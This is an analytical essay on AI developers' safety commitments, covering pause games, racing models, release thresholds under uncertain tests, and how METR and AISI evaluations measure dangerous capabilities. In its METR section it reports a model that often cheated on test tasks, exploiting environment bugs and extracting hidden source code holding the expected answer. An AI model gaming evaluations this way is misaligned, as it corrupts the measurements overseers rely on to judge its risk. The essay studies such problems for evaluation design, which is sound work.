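The strongest reason to leave the decision open is that a rule written early cannot reflect what people learn later. Lohmann points out that economists' models regularly turn out to be wrong, and that a steady 2 percent inflation target would be bad policy during a war or a bank run. Halac and Yared, who study fiscal rules, similarly note that no constitution can set out the right response to every shock.

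The gap in knowledge may be wider for AI. Someone who writes a threshold two years ahead doesn't know how well monitoring will work by then, which safeguards attackers will have learned to defeat, or whether a model will help defenders more than criminals. The people deciding whether to launch will know much more about these things. A rule that forces them to ignore what they know could delay a tool that repairs software flaws, or keep staff working on a protection that no longer matters.

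Suppose that when a developer writes its rule, there is a 60 percent chance that the future model will be dangerous. A pause causes a loss of 2 units, and releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 10. A rule that always requires a pause has a loss of 2. If the developer instead waits, learns whether the model is dangerous and pauses only if it is, the average loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so discretion is better.

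But suppose that under commercial pressure the developer talks itself into clearing a dangerous model with probability q. The average loss from discretion becomes 0.6 × [2(1 − q) + 10q], or 1.2 + 4.8q, which exceeds 2 when q is above one in six. People who agree on every fact about the model can therefore still disagree about the rule, because they differ on whether to trust the developer's judgement.

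Frequent revision can also do harm. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that repeatedly re-estimated how firms responded to an investment tax credit, then reset the credit to the best level. In one example, the first two revisions improved results, but performance worsened after the third and ended well below what it would have been if the government had left the credit alone. Firms had adjusted to the way the government made policy, and its estimates did not account for this. A developer that revises its rule after each launch might have a similar problem as staff and rivals learn that the rule will change.

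### A minimum, with freedom above it

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, work out how much freedom to leave for a later decision when new information will help it but temptation may distort it. In their model, a saver decides in advance which combinations of spending and saving she will be allowed to choose from. She later learns θ, how much she needs money at that point, which nobody else can check. When she sets the rule, she values spending c and savings k at θU(c) + W(k), but when she chooses, she values them at θU(c) + βW(k), where β is at most 1 and a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend.

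"Commitment vs. Flexibility" concludes that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. A tempted person with need θ makes the same choices as an untempted person with need θ/β, where a lower β means stronger temptation. If β is 0.8, a true need of 1.0 looks like 1.25. If true need never exceeds 1.5, anyone whose need is above 1.2 will ask for more spending than any true need could justify, so leaving that person free to choose has no benefit.

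The minimum should start to bind earlier than that. The cutoff is the need θₚ at which the exaggerated claim, θₚ/β, equals the average true need of everyone at or above θₚ. If needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the minimum binds in about 27 percent of cases when β is 0.9, in half of them when β is 0.8, and in all of them when β is 0.5, which leaves no freedom.

A minimum alone is the best rule only if, below the cutoff, the probability density does not fall too steeply as needs rise. The density's elasticity must be at least −(2 − β)/(1 − β), which is −6 when β is 0.8. Almost any distribution meets this condition if the temptation is mild. If the condition fails, a better rule also removes some choices in the middle of the range, or offers choices that deliberately waste resources to give people less reason to exaggerate their needs. Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of the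 results in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*. They showed that such waste can be part of the best rule even with only two possible levels of need, and that it can fall on people with the greatest need.

Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a government that knows more than its citizens about the value of public services but is too inclined to spend. The best constitution then includes a spending cap. A developer's leaders are in a comparable position because they know more than outsiders about what a launch is worth and probably want it more. By analogy, they should be free to add protection but unable to go below a fixed minimum, however urgent the launch seems. That minimum should be higher when commercial pressure is stronger.

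The analogy is loose, because the saver in the model knows how strong her temptation will be and cannot lower the minimum later. If an outsider could verify θ, the saver could make the rule depend on it directly, which would remove the conflict between commitment and flexibility. Independent testing of an AI system could therefore allow a more flexible rule, as well as show whether the developer has followed the existing one.

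### Escape clauses with a price

Lohmann's 1992 paper, *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, considers a rule that the policymaker can set aside, but only by accepting a penalty. A policymaker appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the policymaker does. This keeps average inflation low, but the banker responds too weakly when a shock hits the economy. The policymaker therefore keeps the right to dismiss the banker, but suffers politically for using it.

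Suppose dismissing the banker would leave the policymaker 5 units worse off. If a mild shock makes the banker's strict policy 3 units worse for the policymaker than the one the policymaker wants, dismissal isn't worthwhile and the banker carries on. A severe shock might raise the loss to 12. The banker knows the policymaker would then be better off dismissing him, so he relaxes the policy until the policymaker's remaining loss is no more than 5, and keeps his job. The escape clause has changed the policy without being used. Lohmann later summarised the result by saying that the bank gives in some of the time and part of the way, and that in equilibrium the policymaker never dismisses or overrides the banker.

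An outsider could misjudge the advisory group's influence by counting how often OpenAI's leaders override its recommendations. If they never do, the group may be very influential, or it may recommend only what it expects them to accept.

If the penalty for using the escape clause is too low, policymakers will use it whenever the rule is inconvenient, and if it is too high, they will follow the rule even in emergencies it was not designed for. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, identify the penalty for reneging as a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments. A company that expects to need an exception may prefer a vague policy to a firm one with a heavy penalty for breaking it.

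The escape clause that METR suggested in 2023 carried a penalty of this kind, since a developer that used it would have to admit that its own scaling was no longer safe. But whether a developer could use the clause depended on the danger from other developers' scaling, and such a condition can be self-fulfilling. If two developers may each continue when the other does, and neither can see clearly what the other is doing, each can cite its fear of the other to justify continuing.

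### Two developers and a pause rule

Suppose two developers have each promised to pause under certain conditions, and those conditions now hold for both. Each decides whether to keep the rule without seeing the other's decision. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both keep it and 1 if both break it, while a developer that keeps it alone gets 0. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on how much a developer gets by breaking the rule alone.

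Let p be the probability that the rival keeps the rule. Keeping it is worth 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p on average. Breaking it is worth 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p if a lone breaker gets 2, and 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p if a lone breaker gets 4.

| Chance that the rival keeps the rule | Keep | Break, if a lone breaker gets 2 | Break, if a lone breaker gets 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
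| 75% | 2.25 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

When a lone breaker gets 2, keeping the rule is at least as good as breaking it if 3p is at least 1 + p, or p is at least one half. A developer in this game breaks the pause only if it fears that its rival will, so a believable promise can be enough to preserve the pause. When a lone breaker gets 4, breaking is better by exactly 1 whatever the rival does, so a developer will launch even if it is certain of its rival's good faith.

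Much of the disagreement about voluntary pauses is over which game the companies are playing. Someone who believes the first company to build a very powerful system will dominate the market for years has the 4 in mind. Someone who thinks a premature launch would damage the company that made it, through accidents or lost trust, is closer to the 2.

Extra rivals make even the easier game harder. Suppose anyone who keeps the rule gets nothing if even one rival breaks it, and each rival independently keeps it with the same probability. For at least an even chance that every rival keeps the rule, that probability must be at least 71 percent with two rivals and 87 percent with five.

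Penalties encourage developers to keep the rule in both games. If a developer that breaks the rule pays a fine f when caught, and others detect the breach with probability d, the expected penalty is df. In the game where a lone breaker gets 4, keeping the rule is at least as good as breaking it once df reaches 1. A fine of 2 is enough if others catch half of all breaches, but if they catch only one in ten, the fine has to be 10. In the game where a lone breaker gets 2, even a small expected penalty helps. With df at 0.5, the probability a developer must assign to its rival keeping the rule falls from one half to one quarter.

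Verification without a penalty can be enough when a lone breaker gets 2. If one developer proves that it is keeping the rule, the other gets 3 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it, so it keeps the rule too. If a lone breaker gets 4 instead, the rival can use the same proof to confirm that it will get 4 by breaking the rule. Verification helps in that case if the developers meet again and can respond to a breach. Suppose each keeps the rule until it sees the other break it, after which both break it for good and get 1 per round, and let δ be the probability that another round follows. Keeping the rule is then worth 3/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ), so keeping it is worth at least as much if δ is at least one third. If slow inspection leaves a breach hidden for one extra round, the breaker gets 4 twice and δ must be at least about 58 percent.

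A developer with a lead over its rivals loses less by being the only one to pause. Suppose the leader would still get 1 if it kept the rule alone, because the rival could not catch up in time. Keeping the rule is then worth 1 + 2p. If a lone breaker gets 2, that is at least as good as breaking the rule, whatever p is. If a lone breaker gets 4, breaking is still worth 1 + 3p, so the leader no longer has to fear pausing alone but is still tempted to break the rule. For the leader to pause in that case, its lead must also reduce what it gains by going first, for instance because it expects to win anyway. The follower's payoffs need not change, so the leader may end up pausing alone.

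### More competitors, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers choose how cautious to be, rather than only whether to keep a rule. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

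A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, the teams do not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Each team makes its best choice given what the others do.

Armstrong and colleagues begin with teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. In the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, lowering safety raises the chance of disaster by ε, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety. With more teams,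 each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by being careless.

Putting numbers into the formulas for all three states of knowledge, with μ at 2, gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
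| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row, and lower enmity reduces it wherever it is not already zero. Less intuitively, a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble that a team unaware of its own strength does not. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's caution depends on its margin over the second team. At full enmity, a leader with a margin of 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

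There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, extra competitors can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak. With e at 0.5 and μ at 4, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. When μ and e are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

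These percentages describe the model and are not forecasts. In the model, the race happens once, one team wins everything, only the winner can cause a disaster, and precautions always slow a team down. Commenters in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, questioned that last assumption because developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. They also suggested adding a government regulator. Either change could make the race less dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues list other refinements, such as different levels of enmity between teams and uncertain information about capabilities.

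The teams in the model also cannot bind themselves. Armstrong and colleagues mention that friendlier teams might agree to move away from the reckless equilibrium, but they do not work out how such an agreement would hold. Their warning about information concerns capabilities, whereas an inspector checking a pause needs information about conduct. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a developer that publishes its test results to show it has kept its rule also shows its rivals how far ahead or behind they are.

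## Where to set a threshold when measurement is uncertain

A developer has to decide how much evidence of danger should stop a release. Tests rarely show for certain whether a model is dangerous, so the developer might release a dangerous model that hurts people, or hold back a safe one, losing revenue and depriving users of something useful. The threshold should depend on how bad each mistake would be and how likely it is.

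### The basic stopping rule

Let D be the cost of needlessly delaying a safe model and H the cost of releasing a dangerous one. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, given the test result and everything else the developer knows. Stopping is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)D. Releasing is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is pH. The developer should stop when pH exceeds (1 − p)D, which rearranges to:

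p > D/(D + H)

If D is 1 and H is 99, the limit is 1 percent. A developer that adopts this limit accepts up to 99 needless delays to prevent one dangerous release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same rule in terms of odds, the chance that a model is dangerous divided by the chance that it is safe. The developer should deploy only if the odds are no higher than D/H. Only the ratio of D to H matters, so the developer doesn't need to estimate the dollar value of a catastrophe.

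The rule assumes that a model is either dangerous or safe, that the developer can only release it or stop, and that no more information is coming. It also assumes that the developer cares only about average losses. (The earlier example with a 60 percent chance of danger charged for the pause even when the model was dangerous. That makes the limit D/H, or 1.01 percent here, so the difference is tiny.)

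D and H should include everyone's losses. A company that bears all of D but expects to bear only a tenth of H would set its limit at 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9 percent. It could then take about nine times the risk that the public would want, even though it applied the formula correctly.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous before testing. The test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. Out of 10,000 such models, 500 are dangerous, and the test misses 100 of them. The other 9,500 are safe, and 8,550 of those pass. So 100 of the 8,650 models that pass are dangerous, or about 1.16 percent. This is above the 1 percent limit, so the developer should stop even though the model passed.

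If the test catches 90 percent of dangerous models, it misses only 50. The probability that a model is dangerous after a clean result then falls to about 0.58 percent, and the developer should release it. In this example, a clean result justifies release only if the test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it catches, is at least about 83 percent.

The weaker test would be inadequate even if it raised no false alarms, because a clean result would still leave a 1.04 percent chance of danger. False alarms are harmful because they hold back 950 of the 9,500 safe models. About 70 percent of the alarms in this example are false, but the developer should still act on every one, because an alarm raises the probability of danger to about 30 percent.

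Most tests produce a score, so a developer can trade misses for false alarms by changing the score at which the test raises an alarm. When H is much larger than D, it makes sense to accept many false alarms to avoid a few misses. But a test that raises an alarm for almost every model is nearly useless. If it catches 90 percent of dangerous models and also flags 85 percent of safe ones, a clean result only lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 5 percent to 3.4 percent. By Kaur's calculation, five independent clean results from such a test provide less evidence than one from a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and flags 10 percent of safe ones.

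Repeating a test helps if the errors are independent. Two independent clean results from the 80 percent test would reduce the probability to about 0.26 percent. But if the second team uses the same prompts and tools as the first, it will probably miss the same models. Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign against a model as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the expert chooses each prompt in light of the earlier answers.

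To measure a test's sensitivity, a developer has to run it on a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the result, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a test's sensitivity is closer to 80 or 90 percent.

Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 10,000 or one in 20,000. If the model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test set, the odds of the higher rate fall by less than 3 percent, while one harmful answer nearly doubles them. If the possible rates are instead one in 100 and one in 200, the same clean result divides the odds by about 14. Starting from even odds, and with H a hundred times D, Kaur calculates that the developer would need 915 clean answers for the more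 common failure and 92,097 for the rarer one. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur compared had 2,100 prompts. The true requirements are higher, because these calculations treat the prompts as independent and real test sets contain many variations on the same prompt.

### Adding safeguards instead of stopping

A developer can often release a model with extra safeguards instead of delaying it. Suppose the safeguards cost 0.2 units, including the cost of blocking legitimate requests, and prevent nine-tenths of the harm from a dangerous model. Releasing with safeguards then costs 0.2 + 9.9p on average, where p is the probability that the model is dangerous. This is better than releasing without safeguards if p is above about 0.22 percent, and better than delaying if p is below about 7.3 percent. The model with a 1.16 percent chance of being dangerous should therefore be released with safeguards.

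Several companies took this course in their precautionary releases of 2025. The case for it depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If they prevent only half of the harm, the range in which they are the best choice shrinks to 0.40–1.6 percent.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a similar middle range in British safety regulation. An operator may not proceed if the risk is above an upper limit, and does not have to do anything more if it is below a lower one. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

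### Buffers and test intervals

Developers can't test a model constantly, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, and the model can change between tests. They therefore need a buffer between the alert level and the danger level.

Suppose a measured capability doubles every four months and the developer tests every three months. The capability can grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, between tests. For a model just below the alert level to stay below the danger level until the next test, the alert level can be no higher than 1/1.68, or about 59 percent, of the danger level. The table gives the alert level for other growth rates and test intervals.

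| Capability doubles every | Tests every month | Tests every three months | Tests every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% | 35% | 13% |
| 4 months | 84% | 59% | 35% |
| 7 months | 91% | 74% | 55% |

At a four-month doubling time, a developer that switches from testing every three months to every six, as Anthropic did in 2024, has to lower its alert level from 59 to 35 percent. It must also allow time for testing and for the response. If testing takes a month and installing safeguards takes two more, a three-month interval becomes a six-month gap.

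Measurement error calls for a further margin. If the true capability might be a fifth higher than the test shows, the alert level falls from 59 percent to about 50 percent. The theoretical model in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) suggests that tests underestimate the danger on average because they miss some abilities. In that model, the gap between estimated and actual danger becomes roughly constant as systems grow more dangerous, so a fixed correction might work if anyone could measure the gap.

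Frequent testing allows a higher alert level but creates more opportunities for false alarms. With a 10 percent false alarm rate per test and four independent tests a year, a safe model has about a 34 percent chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a year. Researchers who repeatedly check the data during a medical trial have the same problem.

Anthropic's 2023 policy combined a fourfold test interval with a sixfold buffer, which left room for effective compute to grow by a factor of 1.5 during testing. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, Google aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and to have an alert before a model came within a sixfold increase of the critical level. Because that buffer is only as large as the interval, it leaves no guaranteed time for the tests. Both companies also planned tests every three months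 to catch improvements from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

Outsiders need these numbers to check whether a buffer is large enough. A later framework that uses Google's terms promises more frequent tests if progress makes the "safety buffer" inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises it for not describing the buffer or what determines how often the tests take place.

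The arithmetic also works only if doubling a score is meaningful, as it is for the number of software flaws a model finds in a day. A multiple-choice score of 60 percent can't double because the maximum is 100 percent.

The buffer does not protect against a sudden jump in capability. If a new training method tripled a model's capability between two tests, a model at 50 percent of the danger level, below the 59 percent alert level, would reach 150 percent without triggering an alert. Only an alert level of 50 percent or lower would have flagged that model beforehand, and guarding against every threefold jump requires an alert level of one third of the danger level. At the usual growth rate, though, a model takes more than six months to climb from one third of the danger level to the danger level itself, so the developer might spend all that time under restrictions it did not yet need.

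A developer can limit the exposure by testing after every major change in training methods or tools, regardless of the testing schedule. It also needs a plan for overshooting a threshold. In 2023, Anthropic said it would immediately lock down access to a model's weights if the model had already passed the next danger level during training. Its chief executive and head of information security would then help decide whether to delete them.

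### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

The stopping rule uses a probability of harm, but most developers base their thresholds on what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues compare three quantities that a threshold could use.

| Threshold stated as | Main advantage | Main weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Easy to measure and to forecast before training | A very poor guide to risk | Choosing which models need closer scrutiny |
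| Capability | Closer to risk, and easier to assess than risk itself | Leaves out attackers' intentions and society's defences | Triggering safeguards or a pause |
| Estimated risk | Concerns the harm directly and is comparable across dangers | Estimates are highly unreliable | Helping to set capability thresholds |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may pose systemic risk. A compute threshold can flag a harmless model and miss a dangerous one that needed less training. Koessler and colleagues therefore want regulators to use compute to choose which models to test, not to decide which to release. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is another indirect indicator that is easy to measure.

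A risk threshold might bar a model from raising the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting such a limit, tracing how an ability could lead to harm, and then placing the capability threshold at the level where a model would exceed the limit. They think companies now mostly consider whether an ability *could* cause great harm and neglect how likely it is to do so, which can make the capability threshold too strict.

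Some researchers would not yet let risk estimates determine decisions by themselves. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and weak points in society's defences. A company also has a reason to produce a low estimate if it knows the estimate will decide whether it can launch a model. One remedy is to have different assessors evaluate different steps in an attack, so that none of them controls the final estimate.

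In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to turn this approach into a common standard for all companies. For each way of misusing a model, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. They also adjust for how the developer releases the model, since open weights usually expose the public to more misuse than a restricted service does.

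Small errors in the estimate for each stage of an attack can produce a large error in the overall risk estimate. If an attack has ten stages and each succeeds 80 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 11 percent of the time. If AI raises each stage to 90 percent, the whole attack succeeds about 35 percent of the time. Two assessors who disagree about whether AI raises each stage from 80 to 90 percent will therefore give risk estimates that differ by about a factor of three.

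Anterola and colleagues present their cyber figures as illustrative. Their estimate of the world's existing cyber losses ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, even before estimating what AI adds. They find too little evidence on biological risk to defend any number. For automated AI research, they propose monitoring the rate of AI progress instead of expected harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update one part at a time. These networks make the assumptions easier to inspect but don't supply the missing data.

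The advantage of capability thresholds is also smaller than it looked in 2024. According to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), experts who see the test results should be able to agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its preset levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) said that the company could not specify in great detail in advance which tests would decide whether a model had passed a threshold. Capability thresholds are probably still the more practical choice, but a developer that uses them has to decide what to do when the experts disagree.

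### The value of waiting

The basic rule treats the decision as final, though an AI developer can often wait and learn more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) examines the choice between preserving a natural area and building on it. People who preserve the area can still build later, but they can't reverse the decision to build. If they expect to learn more about the area's value, building now has an extra drawback, because they lose the chance to use what they learn. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) makes a similar argument about business. A firm that can postpone an irreversible investment should often wait even when the expected return exceeds the cost.

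The same reasoning can reverse the stopping rule's result. For example, a model with a 0.8 percent chance of being dangerous is just under the 1 percent limit, and releasing it now has an expected loss of 0.79. Suppose waiting a month adds a loss of 0.1 but allows a new, independent test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and flags 10 percent of safe ones. If the developer waits and follows the test result, the expected loss is 0.1 for the month, 0.08 for misses and 0.10 for false alarms, for a total of 0.28. Waiting would be worthwhile even if the loss from the month's delay were six times as large.

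This gain disappears if the month produces no useful evidence. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Some evidence comes only from use. If a developer can release a model to a few users and withdraw it when problems appear, it may learn more from a limited release than from another month of testing. A developer that publishes the weights can't withdraw the model afterward.

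Delay can also do permanent damage. Attackers may exploit a software flaw that the model would have found, or a patient may die before a treatment arrives. Anthropic argues in its July policy that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened.

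The stopping rule can account for the possibility that a rival will soon release something similar. If a pause therefore prevents only a fraction a of the harm, the limit becomes D/(D + aH). When a is one tenth, a limit of 1 percent rises to about 9 percent. Koessler and colleagues warn that such reasoning can be self-fulfilling, as with the escape clause that METR suggested. Anthropic's 2023 policy avoided this by excluding other companies' language models from its baseline for measuring risk.

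### When nobody knows the costs or the odds

Nobody knows D, H or the prior probability of danger, and more research won't fully resolve this because H depends partly on moral judgement. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

The next table shows what share of dangerous models a test must catch, for different values of these inputs, before a clean result justifies release. It assumes the test wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models.

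| H compared with D | Prior 1% | Prior 5% | Prior 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | No test needed | No test needed | 60% |
| 99 times | No test needed | 83% | 96% |
| 999 times | 91% | 98% | 99.6% |

No single cutoff works across the table, so a developer that states a precise limit of 1 percent is claiming too much. Whatever the values of D and H, a clean result from a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models can reduce the odds of danger by at most a factor of five, and a clean result from one that catches 90 percent by at most a factor of ten. Someone who thinks the odds need to fall a hundredfold should therefore not accept either test alone.

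Across the whole range, less disruptive pauses should also need less evidence than disruptive ones. If a pause is a thousandth as disruptive and the possible harm is the same, the limit falls from 1 percent to about 0.001 percent. This supports the default pause in OpenAI's 30-minute rule, even if nobody can say exactly how likely a breach is.

This uncertainty is a reason to choose the inputs before the test. In the original example, a developer that lowers its prior from 5 percent to 4 percent gets a probability of 0.92 percent after a clean result from the weaker test, and may release the system. Both priors are defensible, so a developer that picks one after seeing the result can get the answer it wants. Kaur proposes that developers register their decision criteria in advance and publish the cost ratio and the prior with each clean result.

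## How well tests show that a threshold has been crossed

The scoring method can also decide a test's result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got three very different results from the same runs, because the model often cheated and there was more than one defensible way to count the cheating.

### One model, three time horizons

METR was measuring Sol's 50% time horizon. METR pays professionals to complete software tasks and uses their times to measure difficulty, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success on a task of any length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. An agent with a ten-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for ten hours, since agents are usually several times faster than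 people on the tasks they complete.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | At or above 40 hours? |
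|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

Suppose a developer had promised to add safeguards to any model with a horizon of at least 40 hours, about a working week for a person. The same runs would put Sol well below that threshold if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success. Any threshold between about 12 and 270 hours would have this problem.

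Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who wants the task done as specified, but it can underestimate a model that could also have done the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with long projects it never carried out, though the ability to get around a test's restrictions is relevant to a cybersecurity threshold. Excluding the runs in which Sol cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

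The developer would also have to say which figure from the interval it uses. A cautious developer might use the upper end, in which case Sol would reach 40 hours even under METR's standard method.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The conclusion is plausible because that threshold requires full automation of AI research. But a trend is least helpful when a model departs from it, which is when a developer most needs the test. METR had not changed any conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it noted that OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post and that the public shouldn't rely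 on the evaluation as formal oversight.

A 40-hour threshold would have been a poor choice even if Sol had never cheated, because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR added the warning in May 2026 along with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours for that model. The limit comes from a shortage of long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more.

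The lower figures are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting errors in the human completion times could reduce the horizons of the most capable models by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 percent. If the same correction applied to Sol, its 11.3-hour horizon would fall to about 8 hours, or to as little as 4.5. In January, METR (2026) had cautioned that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

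The horizon is also an average over very uneven abilities. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's horizon alone whether the model can do a particular dangerous task.

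METR's measurement could show whether a model has crossed a threshold of about an hour, which Sol passes under any scoring, but not whether the strongest models have crossed the thresholds that matter for them. METR also needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation, and it had published no horizon for some recent models, including GPT-5.5, so a rule based on this indicator would sometimes lack a measurement.

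### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from finding out what is on the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

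AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which the earlier version had never finished, in 3 of 10. Both versions had the same name, and anyone who applied a rule only to the earlier one would have missed the improvement.

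Whether a model that succeeds three times in ten "can" carry out the attack depends on the success rate the rule requires. OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber ability doesn't specify one. If one success is enough, both versions of Mythos Preview have the ability. If the model must succeed at least half the time, only the newer version appears to have it. If it must succeed nearly every time, neither does.

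A sensible success rate to use as a threshold depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker. With a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time, an attacker who can keep trying has an 83 percent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. With a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time, two attempts give about the same chance. But if the first failure alerts the defenders and they fix the weakness, the attacker gets only one try.

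AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering security alerts, so failed attempts had no consequences. Three successes in ten attempts should therefore be enough to cross a threshold about attacks on weakly defended networks. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires the ability to attack well-defended or hardened targets, so even ten successes in ten attempts at this simulation would not have shown that the model had crossed it.

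Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. By a standard calculation, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate of 7 to 65 percent, and 6 in 10 with 26 to 88 percent. Neither result reliably shows whether a model succeeds more than half the time. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about 37 percent of the time. The success on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely.

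Tests are more likely to miss an ability when the model succeeds only rarely. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and a developer could mistake that for inability. Results also depend on the computing budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. A checkable rule would have to specify the success rate, the number of attempts and the budget.

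### A laboratory trial with novices

Karnofsky proposed testing for biological risk by having novices attempt safe laboratory tasks with a model's help and comparing them with a control group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

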